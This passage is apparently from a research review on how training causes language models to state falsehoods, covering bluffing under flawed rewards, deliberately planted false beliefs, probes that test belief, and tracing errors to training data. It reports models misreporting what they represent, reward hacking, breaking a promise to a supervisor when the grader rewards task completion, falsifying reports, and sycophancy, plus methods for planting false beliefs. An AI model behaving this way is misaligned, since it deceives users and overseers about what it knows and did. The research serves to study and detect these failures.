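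The models received a reward of b for calling a correct program correct and nothing for calling it buggy. They still began calling correct programs buggy, because a large reward on one kind of program changed their answers on another. Anyone looking for the cause of a false statement therefore has to consider more than the reward for that statement. In Laubrock's fine-tuning experiment, correct labels in one setting similarly produced wrong answers in another.

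The researchers didn't probe what the code models represented, so these errors could be habits of speech or changes in belief. They also ran each ratio only once per model, although both models behaved alike.

### Did the belief survive?

The logic puzzles provide some evidence about belief. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted a linear probe to the starting model's activations at the point where it was about to answer. The probe distinguished derivable goals from underivable ones with 99% accuracy on held-out puzzles. The researchers then applied the probe, without refitting it, to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing on the easier puzzles.

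These models answered that nearly every goal followed from the rules, but the probe of their activations still scored derivable puzzles higher than underivable ones. Given a random pair with one of each, it ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the collapse is bluffing, meaning that the reward changed what the models stated but they still represented the truth.

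That is the most natural reading, but the probe's scores had also moved. In models that stayed honest, underivable puzzles averaged between −18 and −9, where a score above 0 counts as "derivable". In the collapsed models, they averaged between +2 and +13, compared with +22 to +27 for derivable puzzles. With its original cutoff, the probe classified 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, in agreement with the models' outputs. Someone who took a score above the cutoff to mean that the model believed a puzzle was derivable would conclude from the same data that training had induced a false belief.

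The shift may reflect the answer the model was about to give, because the researchers fitted the probe on a model that was almost always honest. If the probe picked up both that answer and the truth, the decision to say "derivable" would explain the general rise in scores, and the truth would explain the remaining gap between the two kinds of puzzle. A new probe fitted to the collapsed models was also about 98% accurate, though the models may not have used the information it detected.

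So training didn't erase the distinction, and the evidence favours a misreport over an induced belief. To separate the two better, researchers could ask a collapsed model to list everything that follows from the rules, without rewarding any verdict, and see whether the list includes the goal. If the model left out the goal but still called it derivable, the case for a misreport would be much stronger.

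As in the shopping experiment, the prompt contained everything needed to work out the truth. Checking a proof on other puzzles requires the model to keep track of what follows from the rules. That requirement may not also protect beliefs that a model draws from its own parameters.

### Longer runs and larger models

All of these experiments used small models. *Honesty Is a Race* used language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and *TruthRL* and *Beyond Binary Rewards* mostly used models with 7 or 8 billion. The logic puzzles are synthetic, and the reward for them is flawed by design, so the results show what such a reward can do but not how often developers use one. The effect could be weaker or stronger in larger models. With a higher success rate, honest attempts would earn more reward, but a capable model might also find more claims that the checker can't test.

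The method is hard to scale because every reward and every seed needs its own training run. On one GPU, a puzzle run took about 10 hours per 100 steps. The eight runs at 0.95 took roughly 130 GPU-hours, and the whole study took about 810. A frontier developer would have to repeat a much larger stage of training several times, and outsiders usually don't have the starting checkpoint or the reward.

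Branching from a saved checkpoint and training each version only briefly saves money, but the early dips in honesty make it risky. At step 30, the coding model was 0% honest at both pr/b = 1.25 and pr/b = 0.95. By step 100, the 1.25 version had recovered to 39%, while the 0.95 version was still at zero. A developer who stopped both at step 30 would have concluded that the difference in reward had no effect.

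## Models that were given a false belief on purpose

Researchers who plant a false belief in a model already know what caused it, whereas they have to work out the cause of one they find in an ordinary model. They can keep an untouched copy of the model, or teach a second copy the true version of the same fact, to get the comparison that the counterfactual definition requires. They can then run the usual measures on the altered model and see which ones respond to the planted belief.

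When researchers deliberately train a model to state a false claim, they know why it states the claim but not whether it believes it. A model trained to say that cakes bake at 450°F may treat the claim as true, or it may only have learned to say it. The most useful experiments therefore train in the same claim using several methods, some of which should be more likely than others to produce belief, and check whether measures of belief differ between the resulting models.

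### Three tests of depth

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were invented news events dated after the model's training data ended, so nothing in that data could contradict them. Others were plainly absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law.

The researchers compared three ways to plant a false belief. Prompting stated the claim in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The researchers had another model write 20 persuasive versions and kept the one that worked best. Mechanistic editing changed the weights that link a subject to an attribute, without ordinary training. Synthetic document fine-tuning (document training for short) trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and similar texts,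 all written as if the claim were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Slocum and colleagues then tested how deep each belief went in three respects:

- **Use in distant reasoning.** They asked the model that had learned the cake claim to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.
- **Resistance to challenge.** They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to criticise a text containing the claim, and had a second model argue against it for four turns.
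- **Internal likeness to real knowledge.** They checked whether linear probes scored the planted claim like a true statement.

| Test | Prompting | Mechanistic editing | Document training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant reasoning | Mostly passes | Fails | Mostly passes |
| Challenge | Fails | Fails | Passes except on the least plausible claims |
| Ordinary truth probe | Mostly passes | Fails | Mostly passes |
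| Probe trained to catch planted claims | Fails | Fails | Passes only on the most plausible claims |

The prompting column is the most useful for diagnosis. A model that was only following its system prompt used the claim even several steps removed from the prompt's wording, and an ordinary probe scored the claim as true and the real fact as false. Either result could be mistaken for evidence of an induced belief. Only the challenges and the stricter probe showed that the claim depended on the instruction.

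For the stricter probe, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and also used 20 facts they had not planted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics to separate true from false, then tested it on the remaining one. It caught most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all of the invented events from after the model's training data ended and three of the five from before.

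A flag from the probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a claim. The probe relied partly on how normal a statement seemed, and the invented documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may have detected a quirk of the documents. The planted true facts controlled for this, since a probe that only detected synthetic text would have flagged them too.

Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same claim. The model with the altered law of gravity used an inverse-cube law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Telling a model to think harder is a poor way to expose a belief that training has induced. In a Qwen model with six planted claims, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning barely changed how often it endorsed them, even when the prompt asked it to look for contradictions.

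### Training on answers of graded wrongness

A model may adopt a planted claim less deeply when the claim contradicts something it firmly believes. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) varied the size of that contradiction. The researchers had a model write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, then rewrite each answer three times to make it more wrong. A second model rated every version from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five groups. In their example, the mildest answer puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, a middling one in London, and the most extreme has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

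They trained a separate copy of the open model Qwen3.6-27B on each group, and another on correct answers as a control. Then they measured what each copy treated as true on new questions in the same subject.

The three measures disagreed. The models' generated answers were about as wrong as their training answers. But when the models chose between six options, with the order rotated so that position didn't matter, they still gave more probability to the true answer. Before training, the probe separated true answers from false ones most easily when the false ones were absurd, but after training, the more absurd the training answers were, the less the probe could distinguish answers of that kind from the truth.

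A researcher could diagnose an induced belief from the generated answers alone, but a misreport from the multiple-choice probabilities alone. The multiple-choice result is somewhat suspect because the training used only open questions. The model may still have believed the truth, or the training may not have carried over to multiple-choice questions.

Training on bad answers in one subject can also make a model broadly misaligned, meaning that it gives harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. When the training subject was mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to more than 60% after training on the worst. In all four subjects, the share was higher the more strongly the original model disbelieved the training answers. Scores on a broad knowledge test mostly held up, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the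 rise.

### The surviving-belief margin

Few developers would train a model to put the Eiffel Tower in the sea, so Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also changed single facts. From 20 candidates they kept the 12 for which the original model clearly held the true version. One altered fact had Remain winning the United Kingdom's 2016 referendum on membership of the European Union. After training, they measured how far the truth still outranked the planted claim inside the model:

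1. Take true and false statements about the fact that did not appear in training.
2. Run each one through the trained model and have a linear probe score how true it looks.
3. Subtract the average score of the false statements from the average score of the true ones.
4. Divide by the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts, so that results for different facts are comparable.

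In symbols, the surviving belief is

m = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation from the last step. Suppose the true statements average 5, the false ones average 1, and σ is 2. Then m is 2, and the model still represents the truth. If training moves the averages to 2 and 3, m becomes −0.5, and the false version has overtaken the true one. (These numbers are invented.)

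All 12 models stated the false fact in their answers, but those with larger margins were more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that a model becomes misaligned when it learns to assert something it still represents as false. If so, broad misalignment could be an outward sign that training made the model misreport its belief instead of changing it.

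That would be a valuable sign, but the evidence is limited. With 12 facts, a standard 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.35 to 0.93. The fact about Pluto was an outlier, with more misalignment than expected from its margin. It isn't clear whether the figure of 0.96 includes Pluto, because the paper repeats that figure in a sentence that excludes it.

The two experiments linked misalignment to opposite changes in the probe's separation between true and false. When the researchers varied how wrong the answers were, misalignment rose as the separation shrank. When they changed single facts, misalignment rose as the separation grew. The paper treats both as the same internal inconsistency, but the first is a conflict between the multiple-choice probabilities and the probe, and the second is a conflict between the model's statements and the probe. A diagnostician therefore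 can't assume that misalignment always rises, or always falls, as the probe's separation grows.

### One false fact, planted in two ways

The researchers made two false training sets for each fact. For the first, they instructed a model to give incorrect answers based on the false claim and never admit that it was false. For the second, they described a world in which the claim was true, including the consequences, and told the model that it knew the claim was true. They removed these instructions before training, so the copies were trained only on the questions and answers.

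Training on the coherent story implanted the false belief more deeply. Most models trained on it had margins below zero, meaning the probe scored the false version as truer than the real one. They were also less misaligned than the models trained on the instructed answers, for all 12 facts on one set of questions and for 11 on the other. A test of the models' answers would have missed this difference, because both sets of models asserted the same false facts.

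The two training sets differed in more than depth. A simple word-counting classifier could tell their answers apart 89% of the time, but only 60% of the time on a fact it hadn't seen. The instructed answers also scored higher on a direction in the original model's activations associated with sycophancy, for all seven facts the researchers checked. Those answers may have taught the model to comply as well as to assert a falsehood, which could account for some of the extra misalignment. Models trained on the story were still less misaligned at the same margin, which also suggests that something besides surviving belief was involved.

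### A belief that spreads beyond its wording

The experiments so far planted claims by stating them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, planted beliefs that the training text almost never named. They took six beliefs about the self from Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposites of these. For each belief, they trained ten open models on about 343 brief first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The events were the same for all six beliefs, and words that named a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions.

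The researchers tested the result with a questionnaire written by clinicians, with 96 situations and six possible replies to each, one per belief. Some questions asked for an immediate reaction, as in training. Others asked what the person would do, what they would remember, or why they thought the event had happened.

These other questions can distinguish a belief from a learned phrase. A model that learned only some wording should show no consistent shift in its choices on unfamiliar questions. A model that learned a gloomy tone should shift towards all three negative beliefs roughly equally. A model that came to believe it is incapable should choose the replies that express incapability, even on questions about memory or blame that its training never raised.

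All ten models moved towards the trained belief on the untrained kinds of question. Before training, they chose the reply for any given belief 16.7% of the time on average. Afterwards, they chose the reply for the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time. The increase was about as large on untrained questions as on trained ones. Only the model trained on "unlovable" increased its choices of another belief, "worthless", more than its choices of the trained one. Clinicians also confused those two beliefs more than any other negative pair.

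Wu and colleagues then tested several simpler explanations:

- **Fine-tuning alone.** Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't reproduce the effect. In three models, each version trained on a belief chose that belief more often than the matching neutral version, in all 18 comparisons per model.
- **Shared wording.** No questionnaire reply appeared word for word in the training text. Similar wording did make the shift larger, but in Llama-3.1-8B it was still 15 points on the third of questions whose correct replies had the smallest advantage in similarity.
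- **Giveaway sentences.** Models trained on the half of the reactions from which the belief was harder to guess showed a smaller shift overall, but it spread to untrained questions in about the same proportion.
- **General negativity or positivity.** Among chosen replies with the right tone, the trained belief made up 46% to 52%. If tone were all that mattered, it would have made up about a third.

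A further check on Llama-3.1-8B weakens the case. The researchers measured how likely each reply was after the bare prompt "Say something" and subtracted that from the reply's score in each situation. The shift fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular, so much of the effect was a preference for certain replies whatever the situation. That preference could reflect a general belief the model held about itself or just a habitual way of speaking. Models trained on their own reactions also changed their judgments about two fictional people by similar amounts, so the belief wasn't strictly about themselves.

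A different task gave better evidence. The researchers added "I don't know" as an option to multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and measured its probability. They compared models trained to believe they were incapable with models trained to believe they were capable, using only questions that both had answered correctly without the extra option. The "incapable" models gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the "capable" models did. For Qwen3-8B, the probability was 20.3% in the "incapable" model and 3.6% in the "capable" one.

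A learned phrase is an unlikely explanation, because "I don't know" appeared in only 4 of the 343 reactions for "incapable". It appeared in 5 of the reactions for "worthless", which had a smaller effect on this task. The models had not lost knowledge either, since the two versions differed in accuracy by at most 2.2 points without the extra option. The researchers had also predicted the effect, and it was one of two predictions that held in all five sets of models they tested.

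The ratio compares two planted beliefs, so part of it may come from the "capable" models abstaining less than usual. Even so, someone who counted each "I don't know" as ignorance would be wrong about these models, which had picked the right answer when they had to choose.

### Opposed beliefs about the grader

Researchers can also plant a belief to see how a model acts on it and whether training changes that. A model might say something false because it believes its grader, the process that scores its answers in training, will reward that answer. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by planting beliefs about the grader in successive checkpoints of one model lineage.

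The researchers first tried planting one preference at a time, but this didn't work. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must favour it too, and adopted it, so the researchers could not tell whose wishes it was following.

They therefore planted two opposed preferences together. In one copy of the model, invented documents described a grader that wanted a feature and leadership that wanted the opposite. In a second copy, the documents reversed the two. The measure is

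Δ = logit R₁ − logit R₂, where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)).

R₁ is how often the feature appears when the grader wants it, and R₂ is how often it appears when the leadership wants it and the grader doesn't. A positive Δ means the model follows the grader's preference over the leadership's. Log-odds keep the measure sensitive to changes in rates close to 0 or 1.

To check the measure, the researchers trained three models to please a known authority: the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority each time. On three other tests, it was right about the grader and leadership models but showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the model's results had moved towards users compared with the original model.

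They then applied the method to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run behind OpenAI's o3, none of which had received safety training. In an honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it could finish the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Δ |
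|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column is calculated from the rounded percentages. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to avoid bad consequences, gave the same pattern.

In the coding style results, averaged over 14 tests, the gap grew at later checkpoints when the grader was one of the two authorities, but changed little when the conflict was between users, leadership and European law. This is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints absorb documents better, which would widen every gap. The main weakness is that the trend comes from a single training run. The document training may also have changed the models in ways nobody checked, and in more complicated tasks the models didn't always recall the documents.

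The two late copies had been through the same reinforcement learning, yet they broke their promises at very different rates. So whether a model says something false can depend on what it believes about the reward, even when its beliefs about the subject stay the same. This suggests a test for the coding assistant that reports 95%. Researchers could plant in one copy the belief that its grader rewards accurate confidence figures, and in another the belief that it rewards high ones. If the first copy reported 60% and the second 95%, that would be good evidence of a misreport. If both still reported 95%, the assistant might believe the figure, or its beliefs about the grader might not affect what it reports.

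### When a stated belief doesn't govern behaviour

When a model role-plays, it can say things without believing them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* uses falsehoods that historical figures would have accepted. Charles Darwin, for example, would have accepted that a luminiferous aether carries light. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as 15 such characters, some real and some generic. They compared two methods of role-play training with training on bad medical advice, which makes models broadly misaligned.

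| Training | Shift in truth-probe score | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

On the probe's scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. The last row uses different falsehoods, and its probe score covers only those that deny or endorse historical atrocities.

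Training on example answers made models play characters convincingly, but with little sign of belief. The models adopted the character's identity in 98% of answers about who they were, yet usually abandoned the character's false claims after one challenge, often while still speaking in character. They weren't just giving way to any objection, because in 65% of cases they defended true claims that the character would have accepted. Researchers need the probe as well, because the deeper character training made models defend false claims about as firmly as the bad medical advice did, but shifted the probe's reading less than half as far.

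The last row doesn't necessarily contradict *Knowingly Wrong*, where the most misaligned models still represented the truth, because the two studies tested different claims. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested the fact they had trained the model to deny, while the role-play study tested claims about history that the medical training never mentioned. Training could leave the first kind of belief intact and still disturb the second.

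A planted belief can also pass the tests of depth without having the effect researchers intended. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a loophole, such as ending a program before the tests run. Models that learn to do this often become broadly misaligned. A prompt during training that describes the loopholes as acceptable can prevent the misalignment, so Jose and Stastny tried to plant the same view beforehand. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws.

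By the usual standards, the model had adopted the false belief. It expressed the new view when asked directly, applied it in related tasks, held to it more often than the original model when challenged, and judged its own hacks more favourably. But when the researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach it to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for the other models. Learning to hack shouldn't have made the model misaligned if it really regarded hacking as acceptable.

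In a second experiment, the documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a link that the original model didn't make. After the same reinforcement learning, the model trained on these documents did judge actions by their consequences more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that document training can add a new association but doesn't easily override an old one, such as the link between hacking and bad character.

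How a model generalises from later training is a demanding test of belief, but perhaps not of belief alone. Training can strengthen an association regardless of what the model would say about it, and the documents themselves may have linked hacking more closely to misalignment. The result comes from one model and one training environment. Still, it gives developers a reason to be cautious about expecting a reassuring belief they planted to control what a model learns next, even if that belief has passed the tests.

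### From example text to reward

Nearly all of these beliefs came from text that the model learned to predict or imitate. A reward favours some answers over others without supplying reasons for them. None of these researchers used text to plant a false claim in one copy of a model and reward to plant the same claim in another, so nobody knows whether the two beliefs would look alike.

*Knowingly Wrong* used two versions of each fact, and models held the false claim more deeply when the answers came from a coherent world. A reward for sounding sure provides no such world, which is one reason to expect rewards to work differently and mostly produce misreports. The bluffing models in Bottman and Oblomkov's reward experiments fit this fairly well. But Wu and colleagues' models picked up a belief from reactions that hardly ever stated it. A reward that favours capable-sounding replies also trains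 a model on first-person text, so it could plant a belief about the model's abilities in the same way.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues list preference training among the methods they haven't tested. The deeper character training in the role-play study comes closest to testing it, because it used DPO to favour answers in character over the model's ordinary ones. But it also trained the model on descriptions of itself written in character, so the preference objective may not have caused the change in the probe's readings.

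In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) did reward a model for acting on a planted belief. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each with its fact stated in the prompt, so that the model would treat any new fact placed there as its own knowledge. The model still tended to mention that the prompt was its source, so they used reinforcement learning to reward answers that acted on the fact without naming the source in the reply or the reasoning before it.

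After it was rewarded, the model mentioned the source of the facts less often, and a method that translates activations into words found little sign that it regarded them as false. The method had also found little sign of this before the reward, so its result can't show that the reward deepened the belief. The model got the same reward for believing a fact as for hiding where the fact came from, and Sutradhar and Roger warn that this makes their main measure of belief harder to trust.

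The same problem could arise by accident in ordinary training. If users prefer a coding assistant that stands by its answers, the reward will teach it to hold firm when challenged. It would then pass a test of whether it resists challenges, even if internal measures still showed 60% confidence that its fix was correct.

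## Tracing an error back to training examples

Researchers who plant a false belief start from the training text and look for its effects, but a developer who discovers one in a finished model has to work backwards from the error to the examples that produced it. Training-data attribution methods do this by giving each training example a score that estimates how much it contributed to a particular output.

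The ideal test is to remove one example, retrain the model and see whether the output changes. If the coding assistant reports 95% when a certain forum post is in its training data and 80% when it isn't, the post accounts for 15 points. Nobody can run this test on every example, because each one would need its own training run. The test also runs into the preemption problem. If a thousand posts teach the same habit, removing any one of them changes nothing, so the test would miss their influence.

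### The gradient shortcut

The gradient of an example's loss lists how much the loss would change with a slight increase in each of the model's parameters. Training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient to reduce the loss. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one should therefore also reduce the loss on the other.

Influence functions turn this idea into an estimate of what retraining would show. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

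I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

- **q** is the output to explain, such as the answer "95%". Its loss L(q) is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it.
- **∇L(q)** is the gradient of that loss at the finished model.
- **z** is a training example, and **∇L(z)** is the gradient of its loss.
- **H**, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, the rest of the data holds the parameters in place, so removing one example moves them less. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this.

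A positive score means training on z made q more likely. With n training examples, removing z should raise the loss on q by about I(z, q)/n.

Suppose a model has two parameters and 1,000 training examples, and the gradient for the answer "95%" is (2, 1). Example A, in which a programmer writes "this definitely works", has gradient (1, 2). Example B, in which a programmer writes "I haven't tested this", has gradient (−2, 0). If we ignore the curvature H, A scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 and B scores 2 × (−2) + 1 × 0 = −4, so they seem to have equal and opposite effects. If the curvature is 2 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second, A's score becomes 2 × 1/2 + 1 × 2/0.5 = 5, and B's becomes 2 × (−2)/2 = −2. Removing A would lower the probability of "95%" by about 0.5% of its value, and removing B would raise it by about 0.2%.

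The formula assumes that training stopped at a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with a language model. H also has a row and a column for every parameter, so researchers have to approximate it. TracIn, a popular simplification, leaves out H and adds up the products of the two gradients over several saved checkpoints.

### Do the scores find the right text?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested three versions of the formula in cases where they knew which text was responsible. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain property from a training corpus, then trained small GPT-2-type models on the full and filtered corpora. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For these items, high-scoring training sentences should have the property.

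The results depended heavily on the property. For sentences like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the right construction. For reflexives such as "himself", at most 30% did, while a simple search for matching words found the right construction every time. For facts, such as which city is a country's capital, the figure was at most 35% in one corpus and 26% in another.

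A developer using these methods to find the source of a false claim would mostly be reading sentences that don't make the claim. With one of the better versions and a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the highest-scoring sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These sentences may well have influenced the model, since a name that appears often becomes a more likely answer to any question.

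Facts were also hard to remove. After the researchers deleted the Wikipedia sentences that supported a set of facts, accuracy on those facts fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. Some answers improved: with mentions of Warsaw gone, for example, the model could correctly name Prague as the Czech capital, which the full model had got wrong. The experiment used small models and one random seed, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models.

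In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) applied gradient scores to models' stated confidence, a question closer to the coding assistant's 95%. They had models answer a trivia question and then state the probability that the answer was right. For each case, they retrieved ten training documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability. They then compared the two sets' influence scores pair by pair.

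Documents about the topic won only 44% of these comparisons in OLMo2-13B, an open model, compared with 59% in the smaller OLMo2-7B and 54% in the older OLMo-7B. (I calculated these shares from the paper's ratios.) Xia and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have learned how to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. If so, its stated confidence would look more like an inherited error than a belief about the answer.

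The evidence for that is thin, though. When the researchers left the stated probability out of the text they were trying to explain, the ratios hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but a score meant to explain a confidence figure should depend on that figure. The scores may mostly reflect the question and the wording of the request. The researchers also didn't retrain any model without the documents they identified.

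Another way to check a method is to see whether other methods agree with it. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, and shared words. They tested how often one method's scores predicted which of two training examples another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between the shared-word and text-embedding methods.

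Because the families of methods disagree, an investigator could reach a different conclusion just by choosing a different method. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. The disagreement doesn't show which family is right, and Schoenegger and Roth didn't compare the rankings with retraining.

### Tracing a pattern instead of a sentence

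A false belief should affect many answers, but tracing a single answer may turn up examples that share little with it except wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single output in the formula with a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept, such as sycophancy. The score then estimates how much each training example strengthened that concept in the model.

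The paper also gives approximations that take much less compute. One ignores the curvature and the way each input passes through the earlier layers, which reduces the score to the dot product of the concept direction with the gradient of the loss at the same layer. That gradient roughly reflects the difference between the training answer's activations and those of the answer the model would have given. The fastest version leaves out the model's own answer and measures only how strongly the training example activates the concept. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions. In retraining tests on deliberately harmful datasets, the approximations often did about as well as influence functions, and the full concept method did best.

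Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri used a similar shortcut on an ordinary training run in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). During DPO, the open model OLMo 2 7B had started to comply with some harmful requests that it refused after SFT, provided the request came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit. Their method had four steps:

1. Collect 150 requests that the SFT model refuses and the DPO model answers.
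2. Feed both responses through the SFT model, subtract the activations of the refusal from those of the harmful answer, and average the differences.
3. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs in the DPO data, subtract the activations of the rejected answer from those of the preferred one.
4. Rank the pairs by how closely their difference points in the same direction as the average from step 2.

In each of the five highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected one refused. The lowest-ranked pairs showed the reverse. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating DPO reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, more than removing the pairs chosen by a gradient method or by a language model judge did. Removing all the data from four of the 20 models that had written the answers reduced the behaviour by 84%.

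This is a convincing case because the researchers retrained the model and the behaviour changed. They studied a willingness to comply rather than a false belief, but the method needs only two checkpoints that answer the same prompts differently. A developer could apply it to a question that the SFT model answers correctly and the DPO model gets wrong. The method works best if a limited set of examples is responsible for the error.

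### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Nobody has found a set of training examples that causes sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 exam questions that Olmo 3 7B answered correctly and objected to each answer in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

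The DPO data did not obviously teach the model to give in to users. Only 4% of the examples were conversations of more than one turn. In 11 of these, the user asked for a factual correction, and none showed the model abandoning a correct answer. The data also did not reward agreement in general. A language model that read all the pairs found agreement with the user in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair accepted a false premise, it was the preferred answer 10.6% of the time.

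Blank and colleagues traced much of the increase in sycophancy to the models that had written the answers. In about half the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. On the same test, the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. The researchers rewrote the answers with other pairs of models and trained 15 new versions of Olmo. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of sycophancy explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

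That correlation has another possible explanation. Larger models were also usually more sycophantic, so the trained models might have picked up something else that comes with size. Still, the basic finding held for another model family. The original DPO data for Tülu 3 8B, whose preferred answers came from a mixed pool of models, slightly reduced sycophancy. When the researchers had the same large and tiny Qwen models answer the same prompts instead, sycophancy more than doubled.

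Blank and colleagues ranked the Olmo pairs with a version of Goodfire's method and removed as many as 60,000 of them, with little effect on sycophancy. They took each response's activations from the model that wrote it, whereas Goodfire took both responses' activations from the SFT model, so general differences between the two models could have blurred the direction they were looking for. But a random sample of about 75,000 pairs, less than a third of the data, was enough to produce the full effect, so removing 60,000 pairs would leave plenty of the signal behind however well the method ranked them.

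Other habits of assistants are just as hard to filter out. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the midtraining checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including telling users that their feelings are valid. They removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each of several attribution methods ranked highest, then retrained. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" along with a word such as "feelings", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model tell users their feelings are valid any less. Filtering clearly reduced only one behaviour, refusing harmful requests.

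The same methods had mixed success when the researchers knew the cause. Training on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless ones made 18.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. A language model that read each document and chose 6,000 to remove found 97% of the bad ones, and misalignment fell to zero. An influence-function method found 71%, but misalignment fell only to 12.2%, compared with 13.9% after random removal. A method based on activations found slightly fewer, 68%, but reduced misalignment to 6.1%, so finding more of the bad examples did not always mean finding the ones with the most effect.

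Rosser and Lee suspect that SFT "elicits" many of these behaviours rather than teaching them. The model may have already learned how an assistant talks during midtraining, so almost any assistant data brings out the whole character. In support of this, training on coding problems alone produced most of the same behaviours, though some were weaker and refusal didn't increase. They trained only a small add-on to the model's weights, on about 1% of the full dataset, so a full SFT run might give different results.

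If they are right, a search through the SFT examples for the source of the coding assistant's 95% confidence might find nothing, even though SFT as a whole did raise its confidence, because no particular example would have caused the increase.

### The text or the label?

When researchers find the responsible examples, they still don't know what about them caused the error. A preference pair contains two texts and a label marking which is better, so removing the pair removes all three. To find out whether the label caused the error, researchers have to keep the texts and change the label.

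Blank and colleagues ran this test on the pairs written by the two Qwen models. Olmo's rate of sycophancy started at 12%. It rose to 35% with the original labels and fell to 0.6% when the labels were reversed so that DPO favoured the tiny model's answers. The prompts and answers were the same in both cases, so the labels determined whether sycophancy rose or fell.

The text of the answers mattered too, since the same objective gave very different results when other models wrote them. Training Olmo to imitate the preferred answers, with no rejected answers for comparison, produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy. Six other training methods that contrast good answers with bad ones raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. So Olmo seems to have learned from the differences between the large model's answers and the tiny model's, with the labels determining which answers it learned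 to favor. The labels rewarded everything that distinguished the large model's answers, so training could increase sycophancy without anyone rewarding it specifically.

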